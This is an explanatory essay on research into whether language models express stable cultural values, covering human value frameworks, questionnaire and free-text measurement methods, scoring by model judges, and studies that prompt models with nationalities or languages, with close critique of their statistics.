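# Do language models hold stable cultural values, or fall back on dominant norms when they write freely?

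## What it would mean for a language model to have cultural values

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text, and people ask them for advice about their own lives as well as for facts. Much of this advice touches on cultural values, which are priorities that differ on average between societies, such as putting loyalty to a group above personal independence. Suppose a 26-year-old woman tells a chatbot that a firm in another city has offered her a job she wants, but her parents expect her to stay and help run the family shop, and she doesn't know what to do. She doesn't mention her country. A reply that begins with her career and her right to choose favours independence, while one that begins with what she owes her parents favours family duty. Even a reply that covers both has to put one first, and usually gives one more space.

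Few researchers doubt that language models' replies lean towards certain cultural values, but they disagree about what this shows. One view is that a model has a stable set of values, which would reappear if a user reworded the question or if someone else asked about a marriage instead of a job. Another is that a model has absorbed several sets of values, and details of the request select among them. A third is that there is little more than a default to dominant norms, meaning the norms of whichever population or sources weighed most in training. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as whether models encode values "as latent properties of model behavior". It summarises earlier work on free-form generation, in which a model writes without fixed answer options, as pointing to weak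 and inconsistent cultural signals and a frequent fallback on dominant norms. How far that summary holds depends partly on what "values", "stable" and "latent" mean, and researchers use each of these words in more than one way.

### The frameworks borrowed from research on people

The oldest framework in common use dates from 1980, when the Dutch organisational anthropologist Geert Hofstede published a comparison of IBM employees in seven occupational categories across 40 national subsidiaries. Because they all worked for the same company, he could attribute differences in their work-related values to nationality rather than company culture. He placed the countries relative to one another on a few dimensions, which later research expanded to six. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) describes all six with their usual interpretations, which the table combines with Hofstede's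 own definitions.

| Dimension | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | People belong from birth to close in-groups that protect them in exchange for loyalty |
| Power distance | The less powerful accept and expect unequal power | People expect more equal relations |
| Masculinity (now often "motivation towards achievement and success") | Achievement, assertiveness and material reward; distinct gender roles | Modesty, tenderness and quality of life; overlapping gender roles |
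| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous situations feel threatening | People tolerate ambiguity |
| Long-term orientation | Thrift, education and preparation for a changing future | The past serves as a moral guide |
| Indulgence | People freely satisfy desires for fun and enjoyment | Duty and strict norms hold such desires back |

The woman's dilemma does not fit neatly in the first row. An individualist in Hofstede's sense still looks after immediate family, which on most readings includes her parents, so an individualist could also advise her to stay for their sake. The advice would be collectivist if it assumed that she belongs to a group and owes it loyalty whether or not she chose it. Scoring every mention of family duty as collectivism is therefore a debatable coding decision.

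Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started from individuals instead. He defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group. His 1992 theory has ten of them: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with values that share a motivation next to each other and conflicting values opposite. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested the new division on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. Self-direction, for instance, was split into autonomy of thought and autonomy of action. Both versions divide the same continuum, and Schwartz had said from the start that his divisions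 were arbitrary.

In Schwartz's scheme, the job offer appeals to self-direction, which belongs to a broader group of values called openness to change. The parents' expectation appeals to conformity and tradition, which belong to conservation. People everywhere feel the conflict between these two groups, according to Schwartz (2022), so the woman's dilemma is not specific to any culture. Her wish to help her parents may also be benevolence, meaning concern for the people one sees often, which Schwartz classes separately from conservation. Two replies that both tell her to stay could therefore express different values.

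The third framework comes from the World Values Survey, which polls adults in more than 100 societies. Its Inglehart-Welzel map has two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and one from survival to self-expression values. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first axis measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the second measures how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin, which is very nearly the woman's question. Successive rounds since the early 1980s have found countries in much the same positions relative to each other, even as richer and better-educated populations became more secular and self-expressive. The organisation calls this shift moral progress, so anyone who uses the map's measurements should be aware that its makers prefer secular and self-expressive values.

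### Why an average is not a person

Psychologists usually use the term "cultural differences" to mean gaps between national averages. As Smith and Bond (2019) describe in *Cultures and Persons*, researchers average the scores of equivalent groups of people in each nation and compare the results. Schwartz's theory concerns the values of individuals, but researchers who use it to compare countries also average people's scores.

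Country averages hide a great deal of variation between individuals. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites research in which values and personality traits varied 9 to 15 times more within countries than between them. A country's score therefore reveals little about any one person. Suppose that "variation" means variance, that the distributions are bell-shaped, and that two countries' average scores on individualism are one standard deviation above and one below the mean of all country averages. A person drawn at random from the more individualist country would then be more individualist than a person drawn at random from the other only about 64 to 68 times in a hundred, compared with 50 by chance. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* reports that differences within countries also outweighed differences between countries for most of the concrete examples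 people attach to values. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) presents Schwartz's findings from 82 countries, where individuals also differed substantially in their priorities, while most societies' average priorities came in a similar order.

Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, the *Values Survey Module*, is meant for comparing samples that match in everything except culture. Its page rules out using it to compare individuals and states that readers' own scores "do not reveal your culture".

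A language model does not fit this design well. Researchers can score it on each value dimension and find that its profile is close to the Dutch average. That would not make the model resemble any particular Dutch person, and nobody can say what a sample of Dutch people matched to a language model would look like. Hofstede also warned that studies of new populations usually reproduce the differences between country scores but cannot be expected to reproduce the scores themselves. By that standard, the difference between two models tested under identical conditions is better evidence than the distance between one model and one country.

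### How a lean gets into the text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to apply psychological measurement to models, give the rule, which in words is:

P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

f is the network's function and θ is its parameters, typically billions of numbers set during training. The output is a probability for every possible next token. Software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or always takes the most probable one. In random draws, a setting called temperature controls how likely less probable tokens are to be chosen. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same text every time for a given prompt.

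In pre-training, developers adjust the parameters θ until the network predicts the next token well across a very large collection of books, articles and websites. The network learns facts and the regularities of language from these texts, and it can also learn what they treat as normal.

In post-training, developers adjust θ further on a smaller set of examples that people have written or rated, so that the model follows instructions and gives replies that people approve of. Some norms can gain weight over others at this stage too, depending on which raters are chosen and what guidelines they follow.

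All of this has happened before the woman types a word, and her message changes only the "text so far". So if the model has a steady value, that value must be a regularity in what f produces across many different texts. A country cue (a named country, an assigned nationality, a language, a local detail) also acts through the text. The model's default is what it expresses without such a cue, although strictly speaking every request contains at least one cue, its language.

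### What "latent" can mean

A latent property is one that researchers infer from outputs rather than observe directly. The term covers at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It can mean a statistical factor: a quantity that accounts for the way several measured scores rise and fall together. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, looked for factors of this kind in free text. They paired 33 models with 21 prompts designed to steer a model towards particular values, which gave 693 cases, and scored the text from each case on a long list of specific values. Principal component analysis, a method that searches for the few weighted sums of scores carrying most of the variation, yielded five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence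 and rationality. They then tested the structure with an equation of this form:

score on one value = loading₁ × factor₁ + … + loading₅ × factor₅ + error

Each case has its own score on the five factors, but the loadings, which measure how strongly each value depends on each factor, are calculated from all the cases together. The calculation therefore doesn't show that rule-following is a single trait within any one model. Since every model appears 21 times under different steering, the factors may also partly reflect how the prompts shift scores together. A claim about factors needs correlations across many cases, and those correlations should reappear in cases that the researchers held back from the first analysis.

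A well-known cultural dimension may not be a factor, even in people. Gerlach and Eriksson asked 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students, the questions for three of Hofstede's dimensions from the 2013 version of his questionnaire. They then computed Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to the questions on a scale move together. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. At the country level, it was 0.31 for indulgence, 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance, where the negative value means that answers tended to move in opposite directions. A model's "individualism" score from the same four questions might therefore not measure any one thing.

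In a second use, the latent property is a behavioural disposition. Glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. Likewise, a model disposed to favour independence would do so if somebody asked about jobs, marriages or ageing parents, however the question was worded. The psychometrics review by Ye and colleagues adopts roughly this sense, using "construct" to mean a systematic pattern of responses without assuming a psychological state behind it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern is enough for having values. Human psychometrics separates lasting traits from passing states, and a disposition worth calling a value should be more like a trait. To show that a model has one, researchers need to question it repeatedly across wordings, formats and settings. The evidence is stronger if the model's leaning on one set of dilemmas predicts its advice on dilemmas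 they had not yet tried.

Finally, "latent" can refer to an internal representation. To turn the woman's message into a reply, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A representation of family duty would be a pattern in those numbers that carries information about family duty and has some effect on the reply. Researchers cannot establish this from output alone. They have to find a pattern that varies with the value, then alter it and see whether the advice changes as expected, because a pattern that varies with family duty might only be tracking the word "parents". A network could also represent family duty in detail while post-training kept it out of the advice, in which case tests of behaviour would miss it.

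### Three models with the same average

A single score can leave out a lot of information, as an invented example shows. Three models answer the same large set of dilemmas, each with an independent option and a family option. All three models choose the independent option 60% of the time.

Three models could each choose independence over family 60% of the time, but in different ways. Model A always gives the same answer to the same dilemma, and chooses independence on 60 out of 100 dilemmas and family on the other 40. Model B chooses at random each time, with a 60% chance of choosing independence on any dilemma. Model C chooses independence 90% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Indonesian, and averages 60% because its users write equally often in both languages.

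For B and C, a model asked about the same dilemma twice gives the independent answer with probability p the first time and q the second. If neither answer influences the other, the two agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| Model and pair of askings | Working | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A, any pair | The answer is fixed | 1.00 |
| B, any pair | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.52 |
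| C, both in English | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.82 |
| C, both in Indonesian | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.58 |
| C, one in each language | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.34 |

A study that published only the average would put all three models at the same point on an individualism scale. Repeated asking separates A from B, but it separates B from C only if the researchers keep track of language. A quarter of C's random pairs are both English, a quarter are both Indonesian and half are mixed, so its overall agreement is 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.52, the same as B's. If language were ignored, C's strong and orderly response to it would look like random answering.

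High agreement can also arise by chance. C's 0.82 in English is what a 90% lean would produce even if C had no set answer to any particular dilemma. A's 1.00 is far above the 0.52 that its 60% average would produce by chance, so A does have an answer to each dilemma. The decoding method can also raise agreement. If the choice came down to a single word and the researchers ran B with greedy decoding, B would pick the independent option every time, and a mild preference would look like a fixed rule. Stable values should therefore appear not only when the same prompt is repeated, but also when its wording, format or setting changes.

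Whether B counts as unstable depends on whether we compare it to a person or a population. B is an inconsistent adviser, because the woman could get the opposite advice by asking again. But over a thousand answers it consistently favours independence 60% of the time, which is what we would find by asking people in a country where 60% favour independence. B resembles that population but not its individual members, most of whom would presumably give the same answer tomorrow. A always gives the same answer to a question, but its answers to different questions might still be unrelated. It could favour independence on jobs and duty on marriage, with nothing connecting the two. Agreement between repeated answers therefore doesn't show whether a model's values are coherent, meaning that the values it expresses on one issue predict those it expresses on another.

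### A profile of one's own and knowledge of many cultures

Suppose the woman lives in Jakarta and a man with the same problem writes from Boston. Model A gives them both the same advice. If it does so because nothing about Jakarta or Boston affects its answer, A has a default, and a completely stable one. A model can therefore have stable values and still be falling back on a default, though people sometimes treat the two as alternatives. A default is unstable if it changes when the wording of the request changes.

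A's uniform advice doesn't show whether the model also holds steady representations of how people in Java or Massachusetts tend to weigh such choices, and can express them when a request calls for them. It might write a convincing letter from an Indonesian aunt and return to its usual advice in the next conversation, or it might produce the same stereotyped aunt for every country in Asia. Researchers can only test this by including country cues in their requests. They must then compare the responses with data from people in those countries, including data on how much those people differ among themselves.

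C's agreement of 0.34 across languages is evidence against C having a single value profile of its own. The same result might be evidence that C knows two cultures, but only if Indonesians choose the family option about as often as C does in Indonesian. The numbers here are invented, so they can't show whether that is true. People within one country also differ widely, so a message in Indonesian doesn't show what its writer values.

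Negru and colleagues separate a model's knowledge of cultures from the values it expresses unprompted more carefully than most. They object to studies that assign a model a nationality and then measure its values, because such prompts mix the two. They gave four models from 2024 and 2025, two American and two Chinese, 281 statements from a debate website and asked whether the models agreed. They did this in English and in Chinese, without assigning a nationality. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each shifted significantly between languages on two of Hofstede's six dimensions, but for most other combinations of model and dimension they found no significant difference. They suggest that the models may be aligning their answers to one common profile, whoever the user is.

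That is modest evidence that the models have steady defaults when they agree or disagree with statements. Only 24 of the statements concerned long-term orientation, so a real shift could have gone unnoticed. Negru and colleagues also claim that the models cannot adapt to their users' backgrounds, but their design cannot support this because language was the only cue they varied. A model that gives the same verdict on unpaid internships in Chinese and in English might still answer quite differently when a user mentions a family in Chengdu.

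## How values are read from questionnaires and from free text

Negru and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with statements from a debate website. A more common method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people and score the answers as though a person had given them.

### From 24 answers to six scores

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the 2013 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, which has 24 questions about values and six about the respondent. They asked the 24 values questions one at a time, with a five-point scale for the answers, and averaged the answers over five runs of each question. They assumed the answers to the questions about the respondent, treating a model that answered in English as American.

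A formula then combines four of the averages into a score for each dimension. The one for individualism is:

individualism = 35 × (Q4 − Q1) + 35 × (Q9 − Q6) + C

Respondents rate the importance of time for their personal life (Q1), job security (Q4), interesting work (Q6) and a job that family and friends respect (Q9), from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little importance). They therefore score as individualist if they care more about personal time than job security, and more about interesting work than a respected job. None of the four questions is about duty to one's parents. A model that averaged 1.8 for Q1, 2.0 for Q4, 1.4 for Q6 and 2.6 for Q9 over five runs would score 35 × (2.0 − 1.8) + 35 × (2.6 − 1.4) + C = 49 + C. If one of the five runs had rated a respected job one step less important, the score would have been 7 points higher.

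Researchers can choose the constant C, for instance to fit all the scores between 0 and 100. It doesn't affect the differences between countries in one sample, but it makes a score of 49 meaningless by itself. Masoud and colleagues did not have the constants behind Hofstede's published scores, so they compared rankings instead. They got answers for the United States, China and the Arab countries, first by asking in English, Chinese and Arabic, and then by telling the model in English to act as a person from each place. For each dimension, they checked whether the model put the three regions in the same order as Hofstede's data. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if every pair of regions is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

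GPT-4's average tau over the six dimensions was 0.11, both when the language changed and when it acted as different nationalities. GPT-3.5 averaged −0.06 and −0.39 respectively, and Llama 2, tested only with nationalities, averaged −0.73. These figures are very noisy because three regions make only three pairs. If a model ordered the regions at random, without ties, its average over six independent dimensions would fall within about 0.26 of zero two thirds of the time. GPT-4's 0.11 is therefore no evidence that it grasped the differences between the regions.

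Masoud and colleagues nevertheless say GPT-4 can adapt to cultural nuances, particularly Chinese ones. It put China in the right position on four of the six dimensions, but random ordering would do at least that well about one time in ten, and they examined nine combinations of model and region, so chance could explain the result. GPT-4 put the United States in the wrong position on all six dimensions.

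Some of the questions also make little sense for a model. Masoud and colleagues asked two versions of Llama 2, one fine-tuned for chat in English and the other in Chinese, how often they were happy. Acting as a Chinese person, the English version answered "usually" and the Chinese version "never". A person's answer would describe their own life, but it is hard to say what these answers describe.

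### What the answer format contributes

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models answered political questionnaires differently when they did not have to pick an option. The answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how it worded the statement.

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) applied the same approach to cultural values in *Break the Checkbox*. They illustrated it with a World Values Survey question about how important God is in the respondent's life. They told GPT-4o to imagine being a married 52-year-old man from Berlin with a higher education, and asked it the question in four formats.

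| Format | What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | A score from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important) | 6 |
| Closed, scale reversed | A score from 1 (very important) to 10 (not at all important) | 8, which is 3 on the original scale |
| Open, forced | A clear stance | Spirituality can be personal but isn't a universal necessity |
| Open, unconstrained | Free expression | The importance of God is subjective |

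Reversing the scale alone moved the imaginary Berliner from slightly religious to rather irreligious. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the effect, but Kabir and colleagues found similar shifts in most of their comparisons.

Neither open answer shows how important God is to this man, partly because the open prompts pose a different question. They present a one-sided proposition, such as that abortion is always justifiable, and request an opinion on it. The change is larger for Hofstede's items. In the closed version, the imaginary German states how important it is to him to have pleasant colleagues, while the open version requests an opinion on the claim that this is of utmost importance to Germans. A model could answer the open version from information about Germans without expressing any value. A difference between the formats may therefore come from the changed question as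 well as from the greater freedom.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a country's survey data better when prompts constrain them less. Their results, for five models and mainly three countries, support this only weakly, though they give much better evidence that format changes the answers. On Hofstede's dimensions, one of the two open formats gave the best match in 67% of cases, but with four formats in total, this would happen in about half the cases even if format made no difference. Individual models also moved in opposite directions. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, Llama 3.3's match with German answers to the World Values Survey rose from 57% in the closed format to 75% in the unconstrained one, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 89% to 75%. The published survey results for Bengali prompts also appear to repeat the English ones, shifted by one column,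 so the totals for native languages are unreliable.

Even when the question and its options stay the same, researchers have to decide what counts as the model's answer. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three ways of doing this on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, using open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters:

- The token method takes the model's probabilities for the option letters as the next token and rescales them to add up to one.
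- The sequence method does much the same for whole answers, such as "A. Strongly agree", using perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a string of tokens.
- The text method has the model write ten answers and counts how often each option appears. The model still has to pick from the list, so this is not free-form generation.

The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as the style of the instruction, the order of the option labels and whether the labels were letters or numbers. With all three methods, the answer often changed. The sequence method was the most stable on average, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. For some models, looking up the probability of "A" with a space before it instead of "A" alone, which is a different token, could change the answer to more than half the questions.

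However, as Shen and colleagues point out, a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing. They therefore tested whether a model's answers predicted which actions it favoured. They used GPT-4-turbo to write everyday scenarios for each survey question, each with two possible actions. In one scenario for a question on the importance of family, a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in. The possible actions are to prepare a room or to look for an assisted living facility nearby. The models rated each action separately.

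The correlation between the answers and the ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and for some smaller models it was absent or negative. At 0.3, the answers account for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. So knowing that a model calls family very important does little to predict what it would advise the woman to do about her parents. The true connection may be somewhat stronger, because GPT-4 both wrote and checked the scenarios, and any that fitted their question badly would have weakened the correlation. The ratings are also closed answers, so the test compares two kinds of stated preference and doesn't show what the models would do in a conversation.

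### Turning free text into numbers

Scoring free text takes more steps than scoring a questionnaire. Researchers first have the model write a text and split it into statements that express a value. They then label each statement with a value from some framework and whether it is for or against that value, and combine the labels into a profile. Suppose a model tells a woman that it is her life and she should take the work that excites her, but that she should talk to her parents first because they have relied on her. The first statement supports self-direction. The second might support benevolence, tradition or both, depending on the labeller.

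Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, automated this procedure under the name Generative Psychometrics for Values. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the text into short statements that make sense alone. A second model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that they trained for the purpose, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes it. If the statement is relevant and takes a side, its score is:

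score = P(supports the value) − P(opposes the value)

For each value, the profile gives the average score of the relevant statements. A reply with nine sentences in favour of self-direction and one in favour of tradition, all scoring 0.9, would therefore get 0.9 on both values. The method measures how favourably a text treats a value when it comes up, but not how much space the value gets, which matters a great deal in the advice to the woman.

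Ye and colleagues tested the labelling model on 200 statements about values that were not in its training data. It labelled relevance correctly for 90% of them and direction for 91.5%. They also applied the whole method to 791 people's blogs. About 87% of the individual labels had the same direction as the blogger's overall score on that value. They take this as a sign of stability, but the overall score is an average of the same labels, so much of the agreement was inevitable. The relations between the values roughly matched Schwartz's circle, although conservation was further from the other groups than it should be.

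The new scores barely correlated, however, with those from an older tool, the Personal Values Dictionary, which counts words that psychologists associate with each value. On the same blogs, the correlations for Schwartz's four broad groups of values were only 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues blame the dictionary, which would score a diarist as valuing power because he mentioned money, even though he had found the money and given it to a police officer. They may well be right, but correlations this low can't confirm that the new method measures the same thing better.

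They also compared the method with questionnaires on 17 language models. In the questionnaires, almost all the values rose and fell together because some models gave higher ratings to everything. Free text showed the expected conflicts between values. It was also better at predicting which models a separate benchmark rated as safer, with 86% accuracy against 57% for the questionnaires. However, 17 models are few for such a test, and the accuracy varied widely depending on how the data was divided.

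Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, derived their value categories from text rather than from a ready-made framework. Their method, DOVE, starts with about 15,000 documents, such as essays and blogs, by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. A language model extracts the values expressed in each document, and software groups similar ones into named codes. The software then splits codes that are too broad and merges those that are rarely used, so that "filial respect" and "filial piety" end up in a single code, "filial devotion". The method aims to keep the list of codes short while preserving most of the information about values in the documents. It needs no separate label for whether a writer supports or opposes a value, because each code names something the writer favours.

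The tested models write on the same topics as the people. On the qualities of a good partner, a Korean writer recommended a man who keeps improving himself and puts his family's happiness first, while DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about emotional understanding and respect for a partner's autonomy. DOVE calculates the share of values in each set of texts that falls under each code. It then measures how much the model's shares would have to change to match the human ones, counting a shift between similar values as a smaller change than a shift between unrelated ones.

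Lee and colleagues say this captures the diversity within a culture, which an average score hides. It captures only part of that diversity, because the shares are themselves averages over documents. If half of a country's essays were entirely about family and half entirely about independence, a model that gave the two equal space in every essay would have the same shares and appear perfectly aligned. DOVE uses data on which values occur together in human essays to set the costs, but it doesn't check whether the model's essays combine them in the same way.

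In a validation test, steering a model towards one culture raised its DOVE score for that culture by 5.6% on average, but hardly changed a score based on the World Values Survey. Across 12 models, DOVE scores had an average correlation of 0.32 with success at detecting content harmful in particular cultures, compared with 0.24 for the best of five rival methods. But DOVE's average correlation with those rivals was only 0.06. Its scores also barely reflected how similar cultures were, since models that scored well for one culture tended to score well for another to almost the same degree whether or not the two were alike.

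### Reading values from completed tasks

Researchers can also infer a model's values from how it does everyday tasks. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) used 30 such tasks, including picking a flight, dividing students into study groups and working out a restaurant bill. Six models did each task 100 times, and 100 people in the United States did each task once. On 21 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. The models also differed from one another on 27 tasks, which is evidence against the idea that they all share one profile, at least for values of this kind.

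The restaurant task gave the price of a meal as $352 with tax and asked for the total including a tip. People added 19.1% on average. The models' averages were 9.0% for GPT-3.5, 13.1% for GPT-4o, 15.3% for Llama 3, 15.6% for Claude, 18.0% for Llama 2 and 18.9% for Gemini. Even Gemini's tips differed significantly from people's, despite the nearly identical average, because the test compared whole distributions and people's tips varied widely.

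In a follow-up, Arunasalam and colleagues specified the country. Tips rose slightly when the setting was the United States, but stayed below the customary 20%. They fell slightly for Denmark and Japan, although tipping is rude in Japan. The prompt may partly explain why tips moved in the right direction but stayed close to the model's default. It gave the bill in dollars and asked for a total "with tip included", so a model that followed Japanese custom would have had to ignore the request. A fairer test would ask what to pay and let the model decide whether to tip.

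They also reworded the prompts in three ways and put the options in three other orders, testing each kind of change on two tasks. Rewording didn't change most outcomes, though GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models varied occasionally. Reordering the options changed all six models' choices substantially, but never made them resemble the human ones. Option order therefore affects choices between flights as well as survey answers. It can't explain all the differences between the models and people, because 19 of the 30 tasks had no ordered options.

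Inferring values from a model's choices avoids asking the model about them, but researchers still have to decide which value a choice expresses. In one task, three quarters of the people chose a $50 fruit basket from a farmers' market over a $45 one from a chain store, while five of the six models almost never did. Arunasalam and colleagues classed this task under financial priorities, but a buyer might equally have wanted to support local farmers or expected fresher fruit.

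### When a model does the scoring

The main argument for free text is that it is closer to how people use language models. The woman would not ask for a number from 1 to 10, and a written reply can hedge, set conditions or question her assumptions. How much of this a test captures depends on the prompt, since some open-ended prompts are much closer to closed questions than others. Asked whether abortion is always justifiable, a model can do little except agree, disagree or decline, even in its own words. An essay topic such as the qualities of a good partner lets it choose which values to bring in.

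The other difficulty is that free text has to be scored, usually by another language model. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, GPT-4o converted the open answers into survey options, including some it had written itself. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these conversions and found about 96% accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also agreed well with GPT-4o on a sample of 100. However, a high average accuracy can hide errors on the topics that matter most. For the World Values Survey, people and GPT-4o disagreed mostly over how to score answers about God, homosexuality and abortion, which are among the topics that separate societies most clearly on the survey's map. GPT-4o readily assigned numbers to hedged answers that people found hard to score.

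Refusals are a problem too. In the open formats, models gave no usable answer in about 5 to 7% of cases when the setting was Germany or the United States, but always gave one for Bangladesh. Many of the unusable replies said that faith or abortion was a private matter. Kabir and colleagues suggest that this reflects the individual autonomy that Germans and Americans prize. If so, the scoring excluded some of the most informative answers. But the models may instead have learned in post-training to avoid controversial subjects, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

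Scoring can also add structure that was not in the text. Ye and colleagues suggest that their method reproduces Schwartz's structure so well partly because the labelling model has learned how values are related and uses this when it assigns scores. If the model lowers the score for stimulation whenever a statement favours tradition, the profile will look coherent whatever the writer thinks. To check how much of the structure is in the text, people could label the same statements for one value at a time, without seeing the other labels.

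DOVE's categories also depend on models because its codebook draws on essays by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick as well as human ones. Lee and colleagues had four people with a background in psychology check a sample of the codes. They also tried replacing GPT-5.2, which identifies the values, with two other models, and the correlation with the detection tasks fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 or 0.29. This is reassuring about the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the three scorers would give any particular model the same score.

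A made-up case shows what a biased scorer does to the results. Suppose it recognises 95% of the replies that favour independence, but mistakes 20% of those that favour family for independent ones. If p is the true share of independent replies, the measured share is:

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

A model with a true share of 40% would then score 50%, and one with 60% would score 65%. Both would look more independent than they are, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 15. The scorer would still rank them correctly, but it may cause some of the similarity when models or personas seem more alike than the corresponding human populations.

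Even the order of the scores is reliable only if the scorer makes the same errors in every language. Suppose it handles English as described but mistakes 40% of the family replies in Indonesian for independent ones. A model that favours independence half the time in both languages would score 57.5% in English and 67.5% in Indonesian, and would seem to change its values with the language. Ye and colleagues tested their method only in English, so their figures can't rule this out for other languages.

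## How strongly a named culture changes what models write

If a model holds several sets of cultural values, naming a country should be the easiest way to bring out one of them. The woman with the job offer could mention that she lives in Jakarta, or a researcher could tell the model to answer as an Indonesian would. We could then check whether the advice changes, and whether it moves towards what people in that country value.

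### Advice for 36 countries

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models for advice. They gave 50 dilemmas for each of five Hofstede dimensions (all except indulgence) to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and Gemma. They wrote all the individualism dilemmas themselves. For each of the other dimensions, they wrote ten and used GPT-3.5 to generate the rest, which they checked by hand.

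In one dilemma, the user's relatives have weak immune systems, and a medicine would reduce the spread of illness if the whole family took it. The relatives tolerate it well, but it gives the user nausea, diarrhoea and migraines that make every day painful. The user asks whether to take it anyway or put their own health first, and the prompt ends with an instruction to choose a side. Taking the medicine counts as the collectivist answer and refusing it as the individualist one. A model's result for a country is the percentage of its answers that fall on one side.

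Kharchenko and colleagues signalled the country in two ways. They wrote the nationality prompts in English and told the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from a country such as Italy. The translated prompts named no country, but put the dilemma in one of 36 languages. They picked languages they could link to a single country, which ruled out Spanish and Arabic. They made an exception for English, which they matched with the United States. They then correlated each model's percentages with the countries' current Hofstede scores. The table gives the results for two dimensions.

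| Model | Individualism, nationality named | Individualism, prompt translated | Power distance, nationality named | Power distance, prompt translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.48 | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| Command R+ | 0.46 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.05 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.40 |

Naming a nationality moved all five models' advice on individualism in the right direction, but not reliably. GPT-4's correlation of 0.39 means that the countries' scores account for about 15% of the variation in its answers between countries. Correlation also doesn't measure how far the advice moved. Suppose a model chose the individualist side 51% of the time for the Netherlands, which scores 100, and 49% of the time for Indonesia, which scores 5, with every other country in proportion. Its correlation would be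 a perfect 1, even though users wouldn't notice the difference in its advice.

GPT-4's −0.49 on power distance is the strongest correlation for any dimension across all 36 countries, but it is hard to interpret because Kharchenko and colleagues don't state whether they counted answers that accept hierarchy or answers that reject it. GPT-4 had the countries roughly in reverse order if they counted acceptance, and roughly in the right order if they counted rejection.

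When GPT-4o answered translated prompts in the 12 languages most common on the internet, the individualism of its answers correlated with the countries' individualism scores at 0.71. They describe this as the only significant result, although they also report −0.66 for GPT-4 on uncertainty avoidance in the same languages. Neither figure is very surprising, because five models, five dimensions, two kinds of prompt and three groups of 12 languages make 150 correlations. With only 12 countries, chance alone produces a correlation at least as strong as 0.71, in either direction, about once in a hundred tries. GPT-4o's 0.45 across all 36 languages is better evidence that the language affected its advice.

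The significance stars in their results are no help either. Of the 50 correlations across all 36 countries, 40 have at least one star, including one of −0.03. With 36 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only 12 of the 50 do. A correlation of −0.03 would need several thousand data points to be significant, so the test presumably counted individual answers instead of countries, even though fifty answers about Italy are evidence about only one country.

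### What the advice test can miss

The dilemmas may explain some of the weakness. Hofstede's individualism includes care for immediate family, so a model that understood it perfectly could still tell a Dutch user to take the medicine. Requiring the model to choose a side also removes most of what distinguishes free text from a questionnaire. If a model told women in Jakarta and Boston to take the job, but began with her parents in one reply and her career in the other, this test would record no difference.

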